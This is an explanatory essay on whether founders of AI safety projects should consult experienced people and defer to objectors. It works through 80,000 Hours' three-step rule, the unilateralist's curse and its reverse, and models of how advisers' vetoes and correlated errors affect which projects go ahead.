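# Consulting experienced people before launching an AI safety project

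## What does the advice to consult before launching say?

People who want to start a project in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, are often advised to discuss the plan with experienced people first and to hold back if enough of them expect it to do damage. No professional body enforces this consultation norm, and a founder who ignores it can usually start work right away. It still carries weight because the field is small and the people a founder would naturally ask often have close ties to grantmakers.

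Suppose a former legislative aide wants to brief lawmakers on the risks of advanced AI. She has a list of offices to visit, a draft presentation and enough savings for four months. A friend in the field tells her to check with others before she books the first meeting. The friend doesn't say who to check with, what to ask them, or what to do if three out of ten reply that the briefings will backfire.

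### Founders, advisers and funders

*Building the field of AI safety* includes examples of projects other than research laboratories, such as university groups like Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, shared offices like Constellation and LISA where people meet and find work, and projects that explain AI risk to a wide public. Founders mostly consult senior researchers, heads of established organisations and career advisers, who have no formal power over a new project. Grantmakers, however, control at least its budget. The largest philanthropic grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Smaller applicants often turn to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose part-time managers assess many small applications, or to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes grants on the advice of several separate recommenders.

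Much of the early money and advice came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their donations and careers. Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, wrote in *The career and the community* (March 2019) that the people giving out money and advice were the same people who worked at the movement's organisations. They were older, more experienced in the movement and better connected than those who came to them. Ngo was writing about career choice and flagged many of his claims as unsubstantiated. But his description fits new projects just as well, so the aide's ten advisers may all know one another.

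80,000 Hours, one of the movement's best-known sources of advice, has published the fullest statement of the consultation norm. It is a non-profit that helps people choose careers and now focuses on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Robert Wiblin and Howie Lempel wrote the original version of the statement in 2018. 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* records that Lempel had earlier worked on global catastrophic risks as a program officer at Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder.

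### The three-step rule

The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* is long, and most of it concerns the ways in which well-meant projects go wrong. The instruction on consulting takes up only a few lines near the end. A founder should:

1. run the project past other informed people in the field;
2. try, where possible, to reach a shared view with them of what the project is worth;
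3. drop it if a significant minority still thinks that it will have a significant negative impact.

The advice is based on the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning people can act alone, harmful actions happen too often, because the most optimistic person decides whether to go ahead.

In the second step, the aide and her advisers exchange reasons. She may learn that a committee has already had a bad experience with a similar group, and her advisers may learn that she knows the committee's staff and has a way round the problem. The third step applies when that exchange has not settled the matter, and it requires her to stop even if the objections have not convinced her. 80,000 Hours is deliberately asking for deference here, which means acting on another person's judgement without being convinced by their reasons. It advises people to keep their own impression of a project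 separate from their all-things-considered view, which takes account of what others believe. They should keep forming their own impressions, since otherwise they add nothing to what the group knows, but when the stakes are high they should generally act on the all-things-considered view.

80,000 Hours doesn't say how many objectors make "a significant minority", and its threshold varies within the article. In an earlier passage on the unilateralist's curse, it says a founder should refrain when most people in the field would disagree. A few lines after the three steps, it describes the unilateralist as someone who pushes ahead although "lots of people" expect harm. The aide with three objectors out of ten could go ahead under the "most" threshold, but probably not under the "significant minority" one.

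80,000 Hours also tells founders to weigh the opinions they gather, not only count them. It recommends gathering many views, because it thinks a large number of non-experts can easily be more accurate than a few experts, and weighting people by their record on similar judgement calls more than by outward signs of expertise. It says an adviser who is convinced that the project is very harmful should move the founder much more than one with a mild doubt, and that a founder may lean more on her own view when she can point to information that the others lack. This advice is sensible, but it makes the third step harder to apply, because two honest founders with the same ten replies could weight them differently and reach opposite decisions.

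### "Not impactful" and "harmful"

80,000 Hours stresses the difference between an adviser who thinks a project will achieve little and one who thinks it will do harm. The first has not given the founder much reason to stop, especially if the adviser has not thought about the project for long, since somebody will always be unexcited. The second has given her a reason to stop, because the concern is downside risk, the chance that a project leaves things worse than if it had never started. The aide can go ahead and test her idea if her advisers say only that lawmakers forget most briefings by the next day, but she has a reason to stop if they say that a clumsy briefing will make those offices refuse to meet anyone else who works on AI risk.

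The distinction between unimpressive and harmful projects is a good one, and using it explicitly could save founders and advisers trouble. But 80,000 Hours blurs it by defining harm broadly, in comparison with what would have happened otherwise. By that definition, a project can do some direct good and still be harmful overall if it draws staff or donations away from something better, or discourages a more capable person from taking up the same idea. The article even says that visible but mediocre work can damage a young field's reputation. An adviser who finds a plan unimpressive can therefore honestly say that they expect it to do harm. The founder needs to ask whether the adviser means that the project will achieve little, use up money that others would spend better, or close off later opportunities. Most people have only the last of these in mind when they call a project harmful.

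Advisers also differ in how likely they think a project is to do harm before they hear the details. According to Ngo, people in 2019 disagreed a good deal about what share of projects aimed at the long-term future do more harm than good, and some put the share quite high. Someone who believes that half of such projects backfire needs very little evidence against a new one to oppose it. Whether a significant minority objects may therefore depend as much on whom the aide asked as on her plan.

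### Where the advice applies

80,000 Hours does not ask every founder to go through this. It reserves the strongest caution for what it calls fragile fields, and gives a list of features by which to recognise them:

- the field is new and has no settled reputation or direction;
- feedback is poor, so that people cannot tell whether they are succeeding;
- experts have reached no consensus, and outsiders judge the problem by the people who work on it;
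- the work involves conflict with another group that could use a mistake to discredit everyone;
- uncovering or spreading sensitive information can cause harm;
- things are going unexpectedly well, so that a random shock is more likely to hurt than to help.

Global health is relatively safe by this test because the field is enormous, people accept it as legitimate, and workers can often measure success. Work on reducing the risk of human extinction is riskier, and policy and strategy for transformative AI might be the riskiest area that 80,000 Hours recommends. The features all concern spillover, the harm or benefit that a project causes to other people's work in the same field. Unlike a failed novel, which wastes some of its author's time, a failed series of briefings may prevent the next person from getting a meeting.

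The last item on the list relies on regression to the mean, the tendency of anything unusually good to be followed by something more ordinary. It assumes that a new project resembles a random shock, but a plan that someone has thought about for six months is not random. The other features are easier to check, and some will matter less as a field grows. 80,000 Hours itself treats reputational damage as a much smaller concern in large, well-established fields.

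How much vetting a plan needs depends on its scale as well as its field. A person running a few events at a university doesn't need much, but a person advocating a major change in government policy does. The aide falls somewhere between the two. Holding six quiet conversations with legislative staff is closer to running the university events, while a public campaign for a bill clearly counts as advocating a major policy change.

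For higher-stakes or independently led work, 80,000 Hours generally suggests spending at least one to three years in an area first, and longer where the work requires much technical knowledge or graduate study. The time is partly for learning and partly for meeting the people whom the founder will later need to consult. The three-step rule depends on having such a network, since a newcomer with no contacts cannot run anything past informed people. 80,000 Hours advises people who struggle to build one to stick to safer problems and methods. It allows exceptions for emergencies such as COVID-19, when some people who could help did not have a year to train. It also tells people who already have the competence and the network that they are probably the right people to take on the risky projects. It is unclear whether the aide has enough experience, because she has years in a legislature and perhaps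 none in AI safety, and the guideline gives no way to combine the two.

Near the top of the article, 80,000 Hours says one of its biggest concerns is that the article might discourage people from starting valuable projects. It guesses, without giving figures, that cautious readers, who least need the warning, will take it most to heart. If that is right, scrupulous founders will consult, hear objections and stop, while reckless ones will never ask, so voluntary consultation may not catch the worst projects.

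### What founders heard in 2018

The article has changed since it was first published, so the current text is not exactly what earlier founders read. 80,000 Hours' *New article*, the October 2018 announcement, quotes the original introduction, which already included the idea of fragile fields, the six ways of setting back a cause, and the remark about cautious readers. The original argued for care because a problem was important and neglected, and the current opening adds the founder's own influence as a reason.

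The suggestion of one to three years is also old. Giving Compass, a website that directs donors to resources, reproduced a passage from an earlier version with the same figure, and "five years or more" for particularly complicated areas. 80,000 Hours has since changed the latter to "longer". In the earlier passage, Wiblin and Lempel also told readers to get adequate training, find mentors and seek advice from people who knew the area better before taking on a risky project in a fragile field.

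80,000 Hours must have revised the text at some point after December 2022, because it now discusses the fraud charges against Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major effective altruist donor. 80,000 Hours (2023) explained that FTX's collapse had changed some of its advice, and said it regretted having held him up as a positive example of someone who earned money in order to give it away. Only the current version is certain to contain the three-step rule. A founder in 2018 may not have read an instruction to stop whenever a significant minority objected, which is a much stronger demand than an instruction to seek advice from experienced people.

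### Two other early statements

The reading list on the *Accidental harm* page of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, includes the 80,000 Hours article and two other early statements. One is a talk on avoiding accidental harm that Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer gave at a London conference in October 2018, within days of the article's publication. The other is Samuel Hilton's December 2019 post on managing risk in policy work.

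Dalton and Vollmer used the example of five researchers who could each release the blueprint of a dangerous device. Four think releasing it is a bad idea and one does not. Vollmer said the fifth should find out what the others think, lower their own estimate of the project's value, and decide against it. Dalton also suggested a majority vote, an idea he credited to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He said this works better than requiring unanimity, which is too high a bar and would lead the group to do too little.

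To illustrate the difference between these rules, suppose the aide asks ten people, and everyone who does not expect serious harm favours the project.

| Advisers who expect serious harm | All ten must approve | A significant minority can stop it | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Stop | Probably go ahead | Go ahead |
| 3 of 10 | Stop | Probably stop | Go ahead |
| 6 of 10 | Stop | Stop | Stop |

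Whether a majority vote is the most permissive of the three rules depends on what we assume about the remaining advisers. If one adviser expects harm, five think the briefings are pointless and four like them, the aide loses a vote on whether to proceed by six to four. Under the 80,000 Hours rule she may go ahead, because one objector is hardly a significant minority and the five who see no point in the briefings do not count against her. This difference arises for most new organisations but hardly ever for a dangerous blueprint, since nobody would call publishing one merely pointless. Where it does arise, the 80,000 Hours version is the better question to put to advisers.

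The two speakers also wanted founders to use feedback to work out how to do a project well, not just whether to do it, because founders can often avoid a hazard once they know about it. They suggested writing a one-page summary so that people can respond quickly, and taking a week or two to absorb criticism before moving on. Vollmer admitted to having collected a lot of feedback in the past and then carrying on with the original plan. Dalton pointed out that fundraising and hiring already provide some check, since donors and recruits judge whether the idea is good. Vollmer agreed in general but thought that an unusually persuasive founder should still worry.

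Hilton wrote for people trying to influence policy from outside government, which makes his post the closest of the three to the aide's situation. He had seen inexperienced people plan campaigns that could do harm. He had also met researchers who were afraid to make any policy suggestions, and funders who largely avoided the subject. He recommended that campaigners deliberate with others and set up a procedure for group decisions. In a later edit, he added that letting the most risk-seeking member of the group lead and always following the most risk-averse one are both poor tactics. He did not say where between the two a group should settle.

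More usefully, Hilton added that the informed people to ask about policy work are policymakers and campaigners, ideally with experience of the topic and the country, and that in Britain anyone can email the relevant government department. He reported that his own views on a topic would change drastically over a year or two of working in it. An AI researcher who has never met a legislator may know which claims about AI are wrong but have little idea how a committee will receive them. The aide needs advice from both AI researchers and people with policy experience, and a founder who hears "consult senior people in AI safety" could easily miss the latter group. Hilton also wanted precautions to be proportionate, with less worry about meeting junior civil servants than about meeting a prime minister. He presented the whole post as opinion and anecdote, so it deserves weight as the view of someone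 with experience, not as a finding.

### Three meanings of "consult"

All three statements use the language of asking and listening, and it covers activities that put quite different obligations on a founder.

Gathering information is the least demanding kind of consultation. The aide asks what has gone wrong in earlier briefings, which offices are hostile, and why more experienced people have left this gap unfilled. 80,000 Hours specifically recommends asking the last question, since others may have already tried the approach or seen a flaw in it. She owes her advisers attention and perhaps thanks, but consulting them doesn't change who makes the decision. One well-placed person may be more useful to her than twenty others.

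Coordinating plans means finding out what other people intend to do and adjusting to it. If another group already has meetings with the same committee, the two might merge, divide the offices between them or agree on who goes first. 80,000 Hours gives an example from its own history. When it announced that it would research careers, it delayed others in the movement from starting something similar. The aide takes on obligations because others will rely on what she tells them. If her plans keep others from starting a similar project, she should not then let hers lapse, as some local effective altruism groups did. The other group needs to know her dates and her message, but it doesn't have to think her project is a good idea.

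Seeking permission gives the decision to the advisers. The aide asks whether she may go ahead, or behaves as though she had asked, and does not go ahead if they refuse. None of the three statements uses the word "permission", and 80,000 Hours would presumably object to it, but its third step gives advisers the decision whenever enough of them expect serious harm. One organiser of AI safety projects described such a case on a forum. The organiser had asked several experts about a planned project, and many liked it but some were worried. The worries did not convince the organiser, who dropped the project anyway because the experts had more experience in the area.

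One email can start any of the three. The aide writes "I'd love your thoughts on this" because she wants information. A senior researcher with ten minutes to spare replies that he is "a bit nervous about it", meaning that she should be careful with one of the slides. If she has the three-step rule in mind, she may count his reply as a vote for stopping.

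## What does consultation correct, and what happens when advisers can veto?

Whether the aide should count that reply as a vote depends on what goes wrong when founders decide alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account of that problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. By the same mathematics, careful and unselfish people will carry out too few good projects if any one of them can stop the others. A founder who consults advisers to escape the curse can therefore end up with the opposite problem if each adviser can veto the project.

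### The most optimistic estimate wins

Suppose N people could each carry out a project. Its true value V is its contribution to the common good, which can be negative and doesn't depend on who does the work. Nobody can observe V directly, so each person forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error. The errors are independent, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each person goes ahead if their estimate is above zero.

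If the project is harmful, a person goes ahead by mistake when the error is larger than −V, which is just enough to lift the estimate above zero. The same person holds back with probability F(−V), and all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

1 − F(−V)^N.

If people's errors in judging a project are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1, a single judge will mistakenly think it worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is 29% with two people, 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten. The chance rises even though people in the larger groups have no worse judgment or motives, and each is as likely to underestimate the project's value as to overestimate it.

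The winner's curse in auctions has the same structure. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. In a large group, the average estimate is usually close to the truth, but the highest estimate gets further above it as the group grows, and when people can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Plenty of other people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

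The problem is worst when nobody can undo the action. It is milder when somebody can, but people still spend time and money reversing mistakes or keep undoing each other's actions.

### Talking, raising the bar and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which says that people in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, or to spoil something alone, until the group no longer does too much or too little. They described three ways to achieve this.

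The most obvious remedy is for people to share their data and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. This can fail because talking takes time, the people concerned may not know who the others are, and the information itself may be dangerous. Some disagreements also persist when everyone is well informed. Still, talking can help a good deal without giving anybody a vote. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might have morally important experiences, describes ten hypothetical organisations that each misjudge a hard case 10% of the time. The chance that none of them goes ahead with a harmful campaign is about 35%. If outside criticism and self-criticism cut each organisation's error rate to 3%, the chance rises to about 74%. The 3% figure is invented, but the calculation shows how much slightly better individual judgement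 helps a group when one mistake is enough to cause harm.

A founder can also correct for the curse by herself, much as an experienced bidder lowers a bid. Her decision changes the outcome only if nobody else goes ahead, so she should ask what the project is probably worth assuming that everyone else who could do it has looked at it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much extra caution this requires when projects' true values and the errors in estimating them are both spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A sole possible actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. With two possible actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

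In this setting, a lone judge who estimates a project's value at 1 would discount half of that as probable error and still expect a gain of 0.5. For one of four possible founders, the same estimate is only the break-even point. All four can apply a threshold of 1 without meeting, voting or knowing who the others are. Doing so cuts the chance that at least one of them starts a project worth −1 from 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still gets started 94% of the time.

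However, if every possible founder concludes from the others' silence that a project must be bad, they will all stay silent for that reason, and their silence will carry no information about the project. The consistent solution is for each person with a favourable impression to act with a certain probability. With fifteen people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and good and bad projects equally common, that probability is about 15%. Nobody runs a field that way, but the aide, who has noticed that no one else briefs these committees, should find out whether others examined the idea and rejected it or merely assumed that someone wiser had already done so.

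Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do such calculations in practice. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) supports that doubt with eight experiments on 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Participants often acted when the option looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. Their dislike of being solely responsible for a bad outcome made them more cautious, but usually not cautious enough. It had a noticeable effect when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

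In one of the games, a group opened box A unless any member insisted on box B, and each member had a private clue of known reliability. Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates this game with numbers fitted to the experimental data. In the simulation, people insist on B once they are about 76% confident, almost regardless of group size. The best threshold is about 66% for a pair, 75% for three people and 97% for fifty, so on these figures people would be a little too cautious in pairs and far too bold in large groups. The simulation is a student's reconstruction for a course, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern, which is that people hardly adjust to the number of others who could act.

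If neither discussion nor private correction is enough, people can agree to follow a rule instead of their own estimates. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that dissenters keep their opinion but don't act on it. Almost any rule works if it takes the decision away from the most optimistic person. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias, though not the tallest person's own mistakes. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those who could act, or imagine such a vote and respect the likely result. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

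The last step of 80,000 Hours' rule is stricter than any of these because it alone lets a minority of the voters stop a project.

### The same curse with the sign reversed

When a project needs everybody's consent, the person with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and the chance of losing a good project grows with the number of people who can refuse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world would weep for him, but one giantess refused. They also cite the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. They call this problem formally equivalent to the one that arises when any one person can launch a project, with only the sign reversed.

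People who cite the unilateralist's curse as a reason for stopping something often overlook that it also works in reverse, when any one person can veto. A writer on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety discuss ideas, was suspicious of appeals to the curse in defence of censorship and checked the original paper. The writer applied the reversed curse to a panel of pre-readers, any one of whom can block a post, and called this a heckler's veto. A pre-reader who blocks what everyone else would publish is in the same position as an author who publishes against everyone's advice, and a vote of the panel would fix both problems.

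Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, gave the name "bureaucrat's curse" to the case in which everyone can veto everyone else. He reported seeing something close to it in the movement, where going ahead after one strong objection feels irresponsible even when it is right. His report is an impression rather than a measurement, but it describes a founder who has learned to worry about the unilateralist's curse and has never heard of its reverse.

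*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that people who can each block a project should raise their estimate of its benefit, just as people who can each start one should lower it. By symmetry with the thresholds above, each of four advisers with a veto should use it only when their estimate falls below −1, so a mild worry isn't enough to justify a veto.

The equivalence is exact only in the model. A dangerous blueprint stays published, but if an adviser talks one founder out of a project, someone else may start it the next year. This is a reason to fear rash action more than a mistaken veto, though a weaker one in a small field, where the next founder may well ask the same adviser.

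### Five advisers and six rules

Suppose the aide has five advisers. Each one estimates the value of her briefings with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1, and objects if the estimate is below zero. The briefings are either good, with a true value of +1, or bad, with a true value of −1. In both cases, each adviser has a 16% chance of making an estimate on the wrong side of zero. In the table, "clearly harmful" means an estimate below −1.

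| How the aide decides | Good project stopped | Bad project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 0.01% | 58% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Two objections block | 18% | 0.3% |
| One objection blocks | 58% | 0.01% |
| Two verdicts of "clearly harmful" block | 0.5% | 19% |
| One verdict of "clearly harmful" blocks | 11% | 3% |

With the same five people and the same quality of judgement, a good project's chance of being stopped ranges from almost nothing to more than half, depending on how many objections are needed to block it. If good and bad proposals are equally common, replacing a majority vote with a rule that two objections block a project stops about five more good projects for each additional bad one. Letting a single objection block a project stops about 150 more good projects for each further bad one. Such a rule makes sense only if bad projects are much more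 common than good ones, or do far more harm than good ones do good. That may be true of work on engineered viruses, but it seems unlikely for most briefings for legislative staff.

Rules that count only strong objections are closer to what 80,000 Hours asks for, since its last step concerns people who expect a significant negative impact. Requiring two verdicts of "clearly harmful" hardly ever stops a good project. It lets through 19% of bad projects, but few of the more harmful ones. A project worth −1 is exactly at the threshold for "clearly harmful", so half of all advisers will rate it above the threshold and half below. A project worth −2 gets through only 0.3% of the time. A project worth nothing either way is stopped 18% of the time under this rule, compared with 97% if a single ordinary objection is enough.

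The same number of objections can favour going ahead or stopping, depending on how strong they are. If exactly two of the five advisers raise ordinary objections, the result favours going ahead, because a good project is about five times as likely as a bad one to produce that split. If exactly two call the project clearly harmful, a bad project is about 65 times as likely as a good one to be the explanation. So the researcher who was "a bit nervous" about the aide's slides should not count towards stopping until the aide has asked him how much damage he expects. These figures assume that all five advisers are equally accurate and use the scale in the same way, so they would not hold if one adviser called every second proposal a disaster.

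### One yes or every yes

Economists had studied the same trade-off three decades earlier. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), a discussion paper that became a 1986 article of the same name, compared two ways of arranging fallible decision makers. In a polyarchy, such as a market, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, and it needs only one approval. In a hierarchy, a project moves up through the levels and needs approval at each.

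If each reviewer accepts a given project with probability p, a two-firm polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and a two-level hierarchy with probability p². The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, however one defines good and bad. If reviewers approve 84% of good projects and 16% of bad ones, as the aide's advisers do, the polyarchy accepts 97% of the good projects and 29% of the bad, while the hierarchy accepts 71% and under 3%.

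A polyarchy and a hierarchy differ only on projects that one reviewer approves and the other rejects. The polyarchy carries them out and the hierarchy discards them, so the choice between the two depends on whether such projects are worth doing on average. For AI safety, this is a more useful question than whether to trust founders or experts, because someone could in principle look up what became of the projects that divided opinion.

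Sah and Stiglitz also considered organisations where a project goes ahead unless someone vetoes it. A polyarchy where any one unit can veto selects the same projects as a hierarchy where every level must approve. AI safety looks like a polyarchy, since founders can usually start without permission. If founders stop at the first serious objection, the field unintentionally selects projects as a hierarchy would.

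Sah and Stiglitz found that a field with more bad ideas needs more levels of approval if reviewers keep using the same standards, but reviewers have reason to change them. A firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check its decision and that other firms have already rejected some of the proposals it sees, so it sets a higher bar than either level of a hierarchy would. In one example where reviewers adjusted their standards and gains and losses were of equal size, the polyarchy did better when fewer than half of the proposals were good. This adjustment is a form of the private correction that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Someone who thinks that most AI safety projects backfire can therefore favour independent decisions by founders with high standards over a chain of approvals. The experiments of Lewis and colleagues are a reason to doubt that founders will set high enough standards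 without prompting.

A committee can require any number of approvals for a project, from one member's to every member's. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how many it should require. A simple majority is best if reviewers are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, and if a project picked at random would be worth nothing on average. If the average project is worse, the committee should require more approvals. When reviewers make the two mistakes equally often, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the committee grows.

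This last result is awkward for any rule that lets a fixed share of advisers stop a project. Suppose the aide asks ten independent advisers instead of five, and seven support the project while three oppose it. With the error rates used above, a good project is nearly 800 times as likely as a bad one to produce that split. Yet three out of ten is the kind of "significant minority" that might make her stop. In practice, seven favourable replies out of ten are much weaker evidence than this figure implies, because real advisers don't make their mistakes independently.

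### When advisers share an error

In the extreme case, the aide's five advisers all share one error because they have read the same memo or rely on the same friend who once worked for the committee. All five give the same answer, so she has in effect one adviser. Every rule in the table that counts ordinary objections then has a 16% chance of stopping a good project and a 16% chance of letting a bad one through. The two rules that count only verdicts of "clearly harmful" stop 2% of good projects and let through half of the bad ones.

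When advisers share the same error, letting any one of them veto a project does much less damage, because five people who think alike can't veto more often than one. The shared error also removes the advantage of a majority vote, raising its error rate from 3% to 16%. And it misleads the aide about how much she has learned, because the replies she receives look the same whether or not the objections are independent. Five independent objections would be more than 4,000 times as likely for a bad project as for a good one, while five objections with a common origin would be only about five times as likely.

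Most groups fall somewhere in between. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of ρ, averaging N estimates is as accurate as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of one half, averaging five advisers' estimates is as accurate as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and averaging a hundred is as accurate as averaging just under two. After the first few people, the aide gains much more from asking someone with a different background than from asking another researcher in the same circle. The overlap Ngo described between the people who give advice, give money and run organisations suggests that the correlation may be high, though no one seems to have measured it.

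A comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the effect with a population in which 90% take their opinion on some topic from one guru. By headcount, anyone who disagrees with the guru is a unilateralist. But the remaining 10% may have reached their opinion independently, and their agreement might be better evidence. The commenter adds that independent opinions are worth collecting only if people feel free to think the group is wrong, and that worry about unilateralists tends to discourage this. The commenter proposes thinking unilaterally and acting multilaterally, which is nearly the same as Bostrom and colleagues' slogan.

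Bostrom and colleagues recommend majority voting partly because it is robust to outliers, but they say it reduces systematic bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. If everyone in the field is wrong about briefings in the same direction, consulting them will make the aide more confident without making her more accurate.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Everyone in the model wants the same thing, and opinions differ only because information does. Sah and Stiglitz assumed the same, and contrasted their work with the theory of voting, which deals with people who have different preferences. The aide's advisers may differ in both ways. One who thinks her briefings will annoy the committee is giving her evidence about V. Another may oppose the briefings because they don't want a louder public debate about AI, whatever the committee thinks. That objection comes from a different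 goal, so it tells her little about V. She can usually find out which kind of objection she has heard by asking what would change the adviser's mind.

Errors in the model are also not biased in either direction, but founders probably tend to overrate their own projects. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* notes that people tend to favour their own ideas, and that the blind spot that let someone think of a plan can also hide its flaws. This strengthens the case for consulting, even for a founder who is the only person able to do the work and so does not strictly face the unilateralist's curse. The essay also drops the assumption that a project is worth the same whoever runs it. People who judge projects less accurately are likely to start more bad ones and to run them worse, so the average harmful project may do more damage than the model implies.

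To correct for the curse, a founder also has to know, at least roughly, how many people could do the same thing (N). For someone holding a dangerous blueprint that anyone could post online, N might be in the thousands. Perhaps three or four people have the aide's contacts in a particular legislature, and fewer still have both those contacts and four months' savings. Her threshold should be above zero, but far below that of the person with the blueprint. Projects that need a grant and several employees fit the model even less well, since one person's opinion is not enough to launch them. They still carry some risk, because two or three optimists can find one another. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* calls this a generalised form of the curse and places it on a spectrum from needing one person's approval to needing full consensus.

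It is also unclear who should get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues mostly imagine a vote among the people capable of carrying out the project. Advisers in AI safety are a different group, and most of them would never brief a legislator. Bostrom and colleagues gave some reasons to include people who couldn't carry out the project. People who once considered a project and thought badly of it never acquire the ability to carry it out, so a vote limited to those who can leans towards action. A project may also affect millions of people who have no say. But they saw a case for excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result, since that person would influence the others without making the same sacrifice. They left the matter open. The choice matters to the aide because panels of AI researchers, former legislative staff and people who have already tried such briefings could easily reach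 three different verdicts.

### Has acting alone mostly been good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the principle of conformity as a general guide. It points out that many people we now admire acted against the judgement of those around them, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov. It also argues that people already have many reasons not to act alone, and that a norm against doing so would discourage them further. They conform by reflex, feel loyal to their friends, and fear punishments that range from execution to the loss of funding and promotion, and working out a better way of doing anything is hard. The post concedes that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for special caution, but argues that people who oppose a project should name the specific harm they fear.

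Bostrom and colleagues had granted much of this. They wrote that it is "not at all clear" that universal adoption of the principle would have done any good on balance in past cases. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with the same access presumably thought that he shouldn't, so if he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. According to the LessWrong post, a 2013 draft went further and admitted that the principle could be read to mean that Galileo should have heeded the Church.

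They answered that we may remember the lone heroes and forget the lone fools, especially if the successes were rarer but more spectacular, and that a broader electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They added that the curse can still be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, because other pressures may have held people back so strongly that the curse brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. They also accepted that the principle would make things worse in a group already biased against acting alone. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* makes a similar point about psychology. If people already conform more than a solitary reasoner should, they may be roughly following the principle without knowing it, and deliberately following it as well would make them conform too much.

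A commenter on the LessWrong post replied that the best historical examples don't satisfy the model's conditions. Galileo and the Church did not want the same things. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their opposition was poor evidence that publication would harm the common good. Members of effective altruism, by contrast, mostly joined because they already had similar ideas of the common good, and they have reason to assume good faith in one another. This is a strong reply, and it means a founder in AI safety has better grounds for listening to colleagues than Galileo had for listening to the Church. But it doesn't show that she should stop when a few of them object. The five-adviser example already assumes that everyone shares her goals, and letting any one adviser veto still stops 58% of good projects.

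Armstrong asked where society already deals with the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing can catch the dangers. An entrepreneur whose idea most people think worthless should often try anyway. In such cases other institutions absorb individual mistakes. He thought the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, in areas with weak regulation, and for new technologies, and he named future AI as a case of all three. His argument applies better to AI itself than to all the work people do on AI risk. A reading group on AI risk faces few of those dangers, while a campaign that could set lawmakers against the whole subject faces more of them and has no later stage of testing to catch the mistake.

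Lewis and colleagues found in a laboratory game that existing pressures do not, on average, restrain people enough. Their results count against the view that instinct alone corrects for the curse. They are weaker evidence about a small professional field, where holding back has rewards that the game lacks because people depend on one another for their salaries.

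## What do experienced people notice that a founder misses?

In the five-adviser example, each adviser contributes only a noisy guess about the value of the aide's briefings. A real adviser may also know that another group briefed the same committee two years ago, that it went badly, and that the committee's clerk still tells the story. This is more useful to the aide than a sixth guess because she can check it and change her plan. Experienced people are often good at supplying such facts, but less consistent at forecasting how a project will turn out.

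### Quiet failures and parallel projects

Projects that fail early rarely leave a record. The founder runs out of money or takes a job, nobody writes a post-mortem, and the next person to have the idea thinks it hasn't been tried. When Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours published *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), one reader replied that they had tried to start such translations a couple of years earlier. They had looked for near-fluent speakers living where the outreach would happen, but found that the local groups were too new and too small to staff a project.

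Anyone planning translations could have learned from this that the shortage was of people, not money or texts, but only by meeting this person or reading far down a comment thread. A founder who repeats a quiet failure usually loses some months and does no lasting damage. The reader thought not much had been lost in this case either. A failure that annoyed somebody is more serious, because the next founder faces that annoyance without knowing about it.

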